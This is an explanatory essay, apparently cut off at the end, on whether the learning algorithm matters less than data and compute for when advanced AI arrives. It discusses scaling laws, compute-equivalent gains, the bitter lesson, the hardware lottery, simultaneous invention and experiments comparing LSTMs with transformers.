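# Does the choice of learning algorithm matter less than data and compute for when advanced AI arrives?

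## What does it mean for the learning algorithm to matter less?

Engineers build modern AI systems through machine learning. They run a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system does tasks like translating a sentence or repairing a program well, instead of writing the rules for those tasks themselves. Training has three inputs. Data are the examples the procedure works through. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The learning algorithm is everything that turns data and compute into a trained model: the structure of the network, the goal it trains towards, the rule for adjusting the numbers, and the related settings.

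Researchers disagree about how much the learning algorithm affects the arrival date of advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at the level of skilled people. Some think that once data and compute are plentiful, people will find a capable method, and it hardly matters which. Others think advanced AI requires an algorithm that nobody has yet. The dispute matters for forecasting because people can extrapolate the growth of computing power but can't predict the discovery of a new algorithm in the same way.

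### One training run

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), an open code package for training a small chat model from scratch, is a convenient example because the whole run fits on one machine. Training takes about two hours on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, which cost about $48 to rent for that time. The run uses roughly 4×10^19 FLOP and produces a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks.

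The data are web text, which a tokeniser first splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program then computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. It works out whether raising or lowering each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would reduce the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this with the next batch of about a million tokens until the run ends.

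The learning algorithm in that loop has four parts. The architecture is the structure of the network. *nanochat* uses a transformer, a design from 2017 that relates all parts of an input to one another through an operation called attention. Before the transformer, the standard architecture for language was the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that processes a sequence one step at a time. The training objective here is to predict the next token. The optimiser sets the size and direction of each training step, and *nanochat* combines two, AdamW and the newer Muon. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it also combines them in a much larger model, using Muon for most of the network because it converges faster and trains more stably, and AdamW for a few parts such as the input and output layers. The training recipe covers the rest, including the batch size, the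 schedule of step sizes, and the split of a compute budget between a bigger network and more text.

The compute for larger runs can be estimated as FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, which *UberWeb* (2026) gives as the standard approximation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model with 32 billion parameters and an initial training phase of 5.5 trillion tokens. By this formula, that phase took about 10^24 FLOP, some 26,000 times the *nanochat* run. The whole project took about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100s, and the team puts the cost at $2.75 million. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took most of the 47 days spent on the base model. The other nine days went to later stages, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes, such as a correct answer to a maths problem, instead of having it imitate examples.

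### The scaling law

Train the same kind of network at many sizes, plot the loss against compute, and the points fall close to a smooth curve. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. Its simplest form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

L is the loss that a run with compute C reaches. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant that sets the height of the curve. The scaling exponent, a, sets how fast the removable part of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

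In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on web text and fitted this law to the results. They set E at 1.9 and found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's reducible loss and about 14% of the LSTM's, so halving that loss takes about 1,700 times more compute for the transformer and about 31,000 times more for the LSTM.

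Such a formula describes only the range in which somebody has taken measurements. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, criticises Gundlach and colleagues for drawing conclusions about 10^23 FLOP from training runs of no more than about 10^18 FLOP (under 10^17 for LSTMs).

The formula also leaves out data, because it assumes that the supply of text grows along with compute. A longer version has one term for the size of the network and another for the number of tokens. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, training on a trillion tokens leaves about 0.18 of removable loss however large the network becomes. So "enough compute" also assumes enough data to train on.

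Finally, loss is useful only as a proxy for skill, and no formula predicts from a value of L whether a model can run a research project.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare two algorithms by measuring how much compute the better one saves. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain, f(C), so that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old one with compute C. If the old algorithm needs 1,000 units of compute and the new one needs 250 for the same performance, the gain at C = 1,000 is 4.

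An example with invented numbers shows why they write a function and not a single multiplier. The old method has a reducible loss of 10·C^(-1/4). Method P has the same exponent but a lower constant, 7.07·C^(-1/4). Method Q has the old constant but a steeper exponent, 10·C^(-1/2). (Real exponents are much smaller; these make the arithmetic easy.) The table gives the compute each method needs.

| Reducible loss to reach | Old method | Method P | Gain of P | Method Q | Gain of Q |
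|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 625 | 156 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 100 | 100 |

P is a scale-invariant improvement: its gain is the same at every amount of compute. Q is a scale-dependent one, and its gain here is the square root of the old method's compute. In general, if the old method has constant A₁ and exponent a₁ and the new one A₂ and a₂, setting the two reducible losses equal gives

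f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If the new exponent is steeper, the gain keeps growing for as long as both laws hold. A gain can also depend on scale for other reasons. For example, the accepted advice on how to divide compute between network size and text was wrong until 2022. The error did little harm in small runs but more in large ones, so correcting it helps more when there is more compute.

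In a small experiment, P and Q are indistinguishable, as the top row of the table shows. Below one unit of compute, Q is worse than P, even though with enough compute it will beat P by any factor you like. A laboratory without a large budget could therefore test Q and discard it.

Algorithmic progress is also awkward to measure. Suppose a developer adopts Q, then spends seven years buying more chips without inventing anything. Its gain over the old method rises every year, which looks like steady algorithmic progress, but its gain over Q stays at a factor of one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of progress therefore depends on the choice of reference algorithm. The growing advantage requires both the algorithm and the compute, whichever accounting rule is used.

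### Where the algorithm ends and the data begin

The distinction between algorithms and data is also unclear. Suppose a team scrapes the web, trains a small classifier to recognise useful pages, and discards the rest. The team now has better data, but it got that data by inventing a method.

Authors draw the line between algorithms and data in different places. Gundlach and colleagues use "training algorithm" for everything except compute, though they ran no experiments on datasets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, count extraction, filtering and curation as data and reserve "model" for architecture, optimiser and settings. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects to calling all progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", since much of it comes from better data. Epoch AI's essay uses "software progress"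 to cover both.

The answer depends on how "data" and "algorithm" are defined. Patel and Han credit data with the larger share of recent pretraining gains, but most of their corpora are different selections from the same crawl of the web. If selecting data counts as an algorithm, much of that share should be credited to algorithms instead.

The value of a filter, like that of an algorithm, also depends on scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of documents to keep rises with compute, from about the top 3% to a predicted 10% in one pool of text and 30% in another at 10^23 FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If that holds up, filtering helps less as runs get larger, which is the reverse of method Q.

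Synthetic data also makes data and compute harder to separate. When a large model writes the training text for a small one, the usual compute count includes only the small model's training, which makes the reduction in compute look larger than it was.

For forecasting when advanced AI arrives, it is useful to define "learning algorithm" narrowly, as the architecture, objective, optimiser and training recipe, and to count the finished corpus as data. Under a broader definition, forecasters can appear to disagree when they don't. If one counts data filtering as part of the algorithm and concludes that algorithms matter, that is compatible with another's claim that architectures don't.

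### Three claims that sound alike

People who say the algorithm matters less than data and compute may mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

The interchangeability claim is that the choice among known methods shifts the date only a little. Whether it holds depends on how large f(C) is at the scale advanced AI will need, compared with how fast compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models. At that rate, a fourfold gain equals about one year of compute growth, and a 10,000-fold gain equals between six and seven years. The evidence against the claim would be a pair of known methods, both carefully tuned, whose gain is already large and still widening in the biggest runs anyone can afford. Careful tuning matters because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time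 on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap they measured.

The sufficiency claim is that almost any general learner, meaning a method not built for one particular task, would reach advanced AI with enough data and compute. The claim includes no date, so a slow method doesn't refute it. An LSTM that needed a thousand times more compute would still get there. The claim is false only if plateaus are common among general learners. A method plateaus when its loss, or preferably its skill at real work, stops improving short of the target while data and compute keep growing. No amount of compute then makes up the difference, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. A plateau in one method rules out only that method.

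The claim that the algorithm matters less given enough resources can be true but useless, because "enough" may be more than anyone will ever have. At a scaling exponent of 0.067, for example, cutting the reducible loss to a quarter takes about a billion times more compute.

The discovery claim is that researchers will find a good enough method once the resources exist. This can be true even if algorithms matter enormously. If the transformer were a thousand times better than the LSTM, that would count against interchangeability, but the discovery claim would still hold if somebody was bound to find the transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to expect such discoveries. The advantage of a method like Q grows with compute, until even a clumsy implementation plainly beats a well-tuned older rival. Finding the method then takes less insight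 than it would have taken earlier.

A method that arrives late and turns out to run on old hardware would count against the discovery claim. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) expects a future kind of AI, unlike language models, that would need very little compute to reach human-level generality. If he is right and this kind comes in ten years, the resources for it will have been available long before anyone found the method. That would count against the claim even if he is also right that people working on a given kind of system get close to the best possible efficiency very quickly.

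## Why might enough data and compute make a capable architecture nearly inevitable?

Three writers supplied most of the argument for inevitability. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, from seventy years of AI research, that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually outperform others. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The hypothesis is that simple networks and simple learning rules produce intelligence at a large enough scale. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote a similar document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in 2017. He restated his hypothesis in February 2026 in a podcast interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

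With some later additions, the argument has five premises:

1. Compute and data keep growing, whatever happens to algorithms.
2. With large resources, general learning methods beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
3. Many general methods are good enough, so researchers need to find only one of them.
4. Trying out a new design is cheap, and many teams can do it at once.
5. The more compute people use, the more obvious a better design becomes.

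If all five claims hold, somebody will have a capable architecture soon after enough data and compute exist, and it hardly matters who finds it or which one it is. The argument depends most on the claim that many methods are good enough, which has the least evidence behind it.

### Do compute and data grow whatever the algorithm?

Sutton treats compute as growing independently of AI research. The cost of a calculation keeps falling, so a researcher who waits a few years can afford far more of them. This is roughly true for most of the period he covers. As Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how chips shape AI research, companies developed graphics processors (GPUs) for games and films decades before anyone trained neural networks on them. Likewise, people wrote most of the text on the web for one another rather than to train AI.

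Better hardware explains only a small part of the recent growth in training compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that computing performance per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, while the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. The remaining factor of about 3.2 has to come from bigger budgets and longer runs, which investors fund because earlier models worked. If the field had been stuck with a much worse algorithm, it would probably have had less compute too.

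Chips would still have improved without the extra money, so a capable architecture might still be inevitable. But it could arrive much later, because hardware that improves by a factor of 1.3 a year takes more than five years to match one year of the trend's growth.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's evidence comes from several fields in which general methods that relied on computation overtook methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 a program beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about chess. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning, which relies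 on even less human knowledge, later outperformed those statistical methods. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

His explanation is that the available compute hardly changes over a single research project, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to better results. Over a longer period, compute multiplies and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.

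This is good evidence against hand-built knowledge, but much weaker evidence that any general method will do. In speech, hidden Markov models (the statistical method that won in the 1970s) were already general, and deep learning still displaced them. Go programs needed to learn how to judge a position, while the 1997 chess program got by with little learning. Vision networks kept convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image and so builds in an assumption about pictures. Sutton himself writes that massive computation arrived and "a means was found to put it to good use". Somebody had to find the means. (He also doubts today that language models are the right thing to scale.)

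Sutton's examples also suffer from hindsight, because he chose them after he knew which methods had succeeded. A fairer test, which he doesn't offer, would be to list every field in which compute grew a thousandfold and count how often a powerful general method followed.

The best reply to this objection is a prediction that the roboticist Hans Moravec made decades ago by extrapolating the price of computing. He estimated that compute would become cheap enough for insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and for the first sub-human systems in the 2020s. He didn't need to know which algorithm would run on the machines, and Gwern judged in 2020 that the dates were holding up. Still, "sub-human" covers a wide range of abilities, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively. Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he gave the idea roughly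 even odds, which was bold for the time but far short of calling it inevitable.

### How many methods are good enough?

Amodei says that cleverness and new techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. He recalls listing seven, which the table groups by training input.

| Factor on Amodei's list | Input |
|---|---|
| 1. Raw compute | Compute |
| 2. Quantity of data | Data |
| 3. Quality and breadth of the data | Data |
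| 4. Length of training | Mostly compute |
| 5. An objective that can scale without limit | Learning algorithm |
| 6 and 7. Normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers stable | Learning algorithm |

So three of the seven factors describe the learning algorithm, and one of these is the objective. A network that sorts photographs into ten categories has nothing left to learn once it gets every label right, but predicting the next word of any text on the web is so hard that even a very good model can still improve. Amodei gives next-word prediction as one example of an objective that leaves this room for improvement, and reinforcement learning towards a goal as another.

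Numerical stability matters because a deep network passes its numbers through many layers. If each of 100 layers enlarges them by 10%, they end up about 14,000 times bigger. If each layer shrinks them by 10%, they end up close to zero. Either way, training fails. Normalisation prevents this by rescaling the numbers along the way. Two standard versions, batch and layer normalisation, date from 2015 and 2016, so they were new when Amodei made his list.

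The list names no architecture, so the most sensible reading is that it gives a specification and any architecture that meets it will do. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, has the same structure. It holds that "once we find a scalable architecture", people can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it's the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The essay's examples of scalable architectures are self-attention (the core of the transformer) and convolution.

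Gwern suspects that several architectures would work given enough data and compute. He thinks recurrent networks "probably would've worked" too, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. Large recurrent networks cost much more to train and are hard to spread over many machines. He also cites Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose team used reward to train networks with a memory on a series of related tasks. The team found that the networks learned how to learn new tasks, whichever architecture it used.

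For the argument to work, a general method also has to be good enough with the compute that people will actually have. Gwern points out that theorists have long had algorithms that solve AI on paper but would need a computer bigger than the universe. He also lists ways scaling could have failed: the text needed might not exist, the models might have to be absurdly large, or abstraction might require an entirely different architecture.

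The main rival view in 2020 was what he calls the weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind. On this view, researchers have to invent the equivalent of a mammal's brain piece by piece, and compute is valuable because it helps them search for each piece. On both views, progress will need enormous compute, but they differ on how many inventions are still missing, which greatly affects how inevitable advanced AI is. If each missing invention has an independent 90% chance of arriving in the next 20 years, the chance that all of them arrive is 90% when one is missing but about 35% when ten are.

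### What cloud computing adds

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a team can test an idea without owning a supercomputer. Barnett estimates that all the training runs in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, including tests of design variants, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. The *nanochat* run uses the same amount of compute and costs about $48 in rented chips. A single rented machine of that type could run more than 4,000 trials of this size in a year, for about $210,000. A hundred teams can do this independently at the same time.

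The transformer isn't an unusual case. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they are faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations.

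Shared software further reduces the work needed for each trial. Hooker describes how AI researchers into the 1990s favoured LISP and Prolog, which suited logic. Most people who wanted to build neural networks worked in low-level languages such as C++. Today a researcher can download an open package, replace one component and keep everything else.

These figures understate the compute that discovery takes. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the published papers, so he missed the failures and the earlier research that each paper relied on. Proving that an idea still works in a large model can also take far more compute than the first test. Excluding the innovations that needed almost no compute, the amount used per trial has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median trial in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, roughly as much as the main pretraining phase of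 Olmo 3, a $2.75 million project. That is affordable for many companies but few university groups.

Having the resources also doesn't mean anybody will use them. Gwern complained in 2020 that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to build something like GPT-3 but hadn't, because they didn't believe in scaling. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that once data and compute were available, conviction was the missing piece. The reply is that one team with conviction is enough. Within two years of GPT-3, several other organisations had trained similar models. But they did so after OpenAI had proved that it worked, so their models don't show that anyone else would have gone first.

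### The hardware lottery

Cheap rented chips help only with designs that run well on them. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it's better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. She dates the invention of backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter, to 1963, and its reinvention to 1976 and again to 1988. Deep convolutional networks existed by the 1980s. Yet the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors were good at following complicated instructions one after another but bad at the huge matrix multiplications that neural networks need, which GPUs happened to do well. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team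 solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This history partly supports the inevitability argument. The algorithm existed before the compute it needed, which is what you'd expect if resources set the date. But the history also suggests that the kind of compute matters as well as the number of FLOP. Progress could have taken longer if chips had been plentiful but of the wrong kind.

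Today's chips create the same problem for newer ideas. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix weaknesses in how convolutional networks handle rotation and the arrangement of parts, run reasonably well on ordinary processors. Hooker reports that their performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and other AI chips, because those chips are optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that engineers may keep tuning hardware for transformers and neglect alternatives, such as text diffusion models, that might be better in the long run.

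One response is that researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build them. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A big technology company can easily afford that, but it needs a reason to expect the design to pay off, which is hard to give when the method is unproven.

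The hardware lottery is therefore a strong reason to doubt that researchers will find the best algorithm, but a weaker reason to doubt that they'll find a capable one, unless all the capable ones happen to run badly on existing chips.

### Why a better design becomes easier to notice

The most interesting reason to expect discovery is Forethought's point that, with enough compute, even a clumsy version of a scale-dependent improvement stands out.

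Suppose a team implements a new method poorly, so that its version needs k times as much compute as a good one. The team will see an improvement over the old method only if the new method's compute-equivalent gain is greater than k. In the invented example earlier, method P has a gain of 4 at every scale, so a team with k = 5 will never see its benefit, however much compute it has. Method Q's gain is the square root of the old method's compute, so a team with k = 10 will see the benefit once the old method's compute passes 100 units, and a team with k = 100 will see it after 10,000. More compute therefore makes it easier to find methods like Q, but not methods like P.

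The transformer looks like an architecture that enough data and compute would have made nearly inevitable. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented it before 2026. Even a terrible first attempt that year would clearly beat an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good version (both figures are illustrative).

With the scaling exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the two architectures, the transformer's gain grows as roughly the 0.28th power of compute. If compute grows 4.1 times a year, the gain grows about 1.5 times a year, and a clumsy team that loses a factor of ten of the gain will see a given advantage about six years after a competent one. But people usually find new methods in trial runs, not in the largest training runs. If trial compute grows at Barnett's 2.5 times a year, the wait is about nine years. These figures extrapolate a long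 way from small experiments, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that "nearly inevitable" could easily mean "within a decade" rather than "immediately".

A ten-year delay in finding a method also needn't delay advanced AI by ten years, provided that somebody finds it before it's needed and that people keep paying for compute in the meantime. Forethought notes that a method that would cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 3 today might cut it by a factor of 100 if somebody finds it later, when training runs are bigger. Whoever finds it then gets the whole reduction at once.

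The claim that trials take little compute is true only of small trials, which can miss a method like Q. It was lucky that the transformer's advantage already showed on one machine with eight GPUs. Other methods may show no advantage until they are trained with a lot of compute.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning may work well only on models that are large enough. A model that never reaches a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. If a small model solves a type of problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce no reward. If a larger model solves it once in ten attempts, the same thousand will produce about a hundred rewards. A team that tried the method only on the small model would reasonably conclude that it didn't work. Forethought cites several studies in which small models levelled off far below larger ones under this kind of training, though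 it calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

Large companies do run large experiments, so it's plausible that one of them will eventually test such a method at the right scale. But this argument relies on a handful of companies rather than a hundred teams, and those few can easily share the same opinion about what isn't worth trying.

### Does simultaneous invention show that discoveries are inevitable?

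A much older argument for inevitability comes from the history of science. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, two astronomers predicted the position of Neptune, and Bell and Gray filed patent papers for the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton later tested their catalogue and found that inventors were more or less interchangeable.

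A list of simultaneous discoveries doesn't show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that count all discoveries, not only the famous pairs. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database, two teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases.

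From these figures, Clancy roughly estimates that most abandoned ideas would go unpublished for at least 20 years. If the chance that another person publishes an abandoned idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%.

Important ideas are more likely to be discovered, because more people look for them. If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12%. But Clancy's point applies to ideas whose importance people can see before they work on them. Few people pursue an idea whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, so it may go undiscovered for a long time.

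The steps towards the transformer fit this pattern quite well. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, so that it could look back at the relevant words of the original sentence. In 2016 researchers at Google used attention without recurrence to compare pairs of sentences. In May 2017 a team at Facebook replaced recurrence in translation with convolutions and kept attention. Five weeks later, a Google team published the transformer, which dropped both recurrence and convolution. Each step was fairly short, and two large companies were trying to get rid of recurrence at the same time because a faster and better translation system was plainly valuable. Their work on translation produced the architecture behind general-purpose AI systems, even though hardly anyone was looking for one.

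However, these teams were reading the same papers, and many of the famous pairs of scientists who made the same discovery also shared sources. *Progression of the Inevitable* notes that Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Discoveries made from a shared literature are only partly independent, so they are weaker evidence that the result was inevitable.

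An advocate of inevitability can accept this, because discovery depends partly on a shared literature, and AI researchers have one. But sharing it may leave a thousand teams with far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a discovery. Clancy also describes how scientists on the two sides of the First World War drifted towards different topics when they lost contact. He gives a similar example from the Cold War. In 1990, when ideas had begun to cross the Iron Curtain more freely, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times that he had asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on problems of that type.

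All of these studies measure how often people find the same idea twice. The inevitability argument requires only that someone find a capable method, whichever it is. Suppose that each capable method has a 2.5% chance of being discovered each year. If there is only one, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years is about 60%. If there are five, and their chances are independent, the chance that nobody finds any of them is about 8%, and with ten it is below 1%. We can't tell from the history of invention which of these numbers is closest. To find out, researchers have to train the architectures that the transformer replaced with modern data and compute, and measure how capable they become.

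## How do older neural networks do with modern data and compute?

Researchers moved from recurrent networks to transformers before anyone had trained a large recurrent network on web-scale text, so we can't tell from the field's history how good the older design could have become. Only a few teams have since trained older networks with modern data, chips and training recipes, mostly before 2025. They found that the LSTM falls further behind the transformer in text and speech as compute grows, while convolutional networks have roughly kept up with the transformer in image recognition.

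### The LSTM against the transformer

An LSTM carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. At every step, learned gates control how much of the old memory stays, what the network adds to it and what it outputs. A transformer instead stores a record of every earlier token and can look up any of them directly, though this takes more computation as the text gets longer.

The scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer come from a small experiment by Gundlach and colleagues. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same public collection of web text. Each architecture works best with its own step size, so they first ran short trials with eight step sizes at each of 11 network widths and used the results to fit a rule for setting the step size in the main runs. In those runs, they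 trained each network on 40 tokens per parameter.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which took the transformer about 10^15 FLOP. To reach a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. If both fitted curves continue, the gap is about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

A widening gap is stronger evidence against the interchangeability claim than a fixed one. If LSTMs always needed four times as much compute as transformers, a field that had never found the transformer would stay about one year behind. With the exponents from this experiment, the delay would keep growing, because at the same rate of compute growth, LSTMs would take nearly 17 months to reduce their loss as much as transformers do in 12.

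However, the experiment is not evidence against the sufficiency claim, because the LSTM's loss was still falling in the largest runs, roughly along a power law and with no obvious plateau.

### How far to trust the widening gap

Even the figure of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation. The largest LSTM would have used about 10^17 FLOP, but the fitted curve for LSTMs doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until nearly 10^18 FLOP. The figure of 77 requires a much longer extrapolation, to roughly 5×10^19 FLOP.

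Small errors in the exponents matter over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues checked how their estimate of total progress changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger. The same test on the gap between the LSTM and the transformer, with both curves fixed at their fitted values at 10^16 FLOP, gives a range of about 40 to 140 around the estimate of 77. The gap widens with compute throughout this range, but its size at the scale of today's models is very uncertain.

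Small experiments can tell us something about large models. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced several essential results about language-model scaling using two-layer transformers with a context length of 100 tokens. This is evidence that small transformers resemble large ones, but nobody has shown that small LSTMs resemble large LSTMs.

A more specific problem is that Gundlach and colleagues used LSTMs with a single layer. When they tried two layers, the results were worse and the exponent was lower, so one layer was probably the right choice for such small networks. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found that LSTMs for speech worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width, and the widest LSTM in the text experiment had 384 units. By the same rule, though, an LSTM with 2,560 units should have ten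 layers. Extending the single-layer curve to large amounts of compute therefore describes a network with far too few layers for its width, and a deeper LSTM might do better.

The training method may also have hurt the LSTM's performance. The texts were 128 tokens long, but Gundlach and colleagues sent the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, a standard way to save memory when LSTMs were common. Training therefore did little to directly teach the LSTM to retain information for longer than 32 tokens, whereas the transformer learned from the whole sequence.

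They did update some of the old training methods. LSTM researchers used to switch off random parts of the network during training (dropout) to stop it memorising a small dataset. Web text is so plentiful that dropout does more harm than good, and removing it cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. There may be other improvements of this kind that nobody has looked for. For example, researchers long believed that transformers trained badly with SGD, a simple older optimiser, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found settings that nearly closed the gap with newer optimisers.

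### Why long texts are hard for an LSTM

In an earlier comparison, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, with 1,024 tokens of context, and measured the loss at different positions in the context. LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the beginning, but worse on later tokens.

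The LSTM's fixed-size memory is a plausible explanation. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, the memory cell of the widest LSTM holds 384 numbers, whether the network has read ten tokens or ten thousand. If a name appears on the first page of a text and is needed again on the fifth, the LSTM must have kept it through everything in between, without any signal that it would be needed later, while a transformer can retrieve it directly from the earlier text.

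The text experiment may understate the transformer's advantage because its sequences were only 128 tokens long, while people now give language models whole books and large collections of code. An LSTM has few chances to forget something important in such a short sequence. However, the 32-token limit on the LSTM's training probably hurt it, and it's hard to say which effect was larger.

Speech gives independent evidence that the exponents differ. Droppo and Elibol, who worked at Amazon, used 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries spoken at home to train LSTMs and transformers to predict roughly the next tenth of a second of sound. Doubling the compute cut the LSTM's reducible loss by 10.9% and the transformer's by 12.7%. Halving that loss would take 63.5 times as much compute for the LSTM and 33.7 times as much for the transformer. At small sizes, though, the LSTM was better.

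By these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.4 in speech, compared with 1.9 in Gundlach and colleagues' text experiment. The advantage may grow more slowly in speech because the speech LSTMs had several layers and some newer components, but the difference may also come from the data, since speech and text are very different.

Droppo and Elibol also found that the same irreducible loss fitted both architectures, and concluded that this loss is probably a property of the task and the data. This favours the sufficiency claim, since it suggests that the LSTM would eventually get as close to the limit as the transformer. But that prediction again extends far beyond the data, and they didn't test whether a lower loss produced better speech recognition.

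### Which changes affect the exponent?

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, concluded that a better architecture lowers error but doesn't change the exponent, which describes how quickly error falls as training data grows. Their team at the Chinese company Baidu measured this relationship using about 50 years of GPU time. For predicting words, they compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which have a substantially different internal structure. Both had an exponent of 0.0656, to within 1%. Two quite different speech-recognition systems shared an exponent of 0.299. Changing the optimiser also made little difference.

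The results from Hestness and colleagues support interchangeability less strongly than they seem to, because they show only that recurrent networks scale much like one another. Both word models they compared were recurrent, and both speech systems relied on LSTM layers. Their paper appeared six months after the transformer but didn't include it. They also measured error against data, while Gundlach and colleagues, like Droppo and Elibol, measured it against compute.

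Different transformer designs also scale similarly. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. When Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four improvements made since 2017, including the way it represents word order, its scaling exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089.

Changing how information moves between tokens has a much larger effect. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models at Google, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They compared the standard transformer with ten alternatives, some of them close variants and others with no attention in part or all of the network. For each architecture they fitted a slope that describes how fast performance improves with compute. (These slopes aren't the same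 quantity as the exponents above, so only comparisons within the study are meaningful.)
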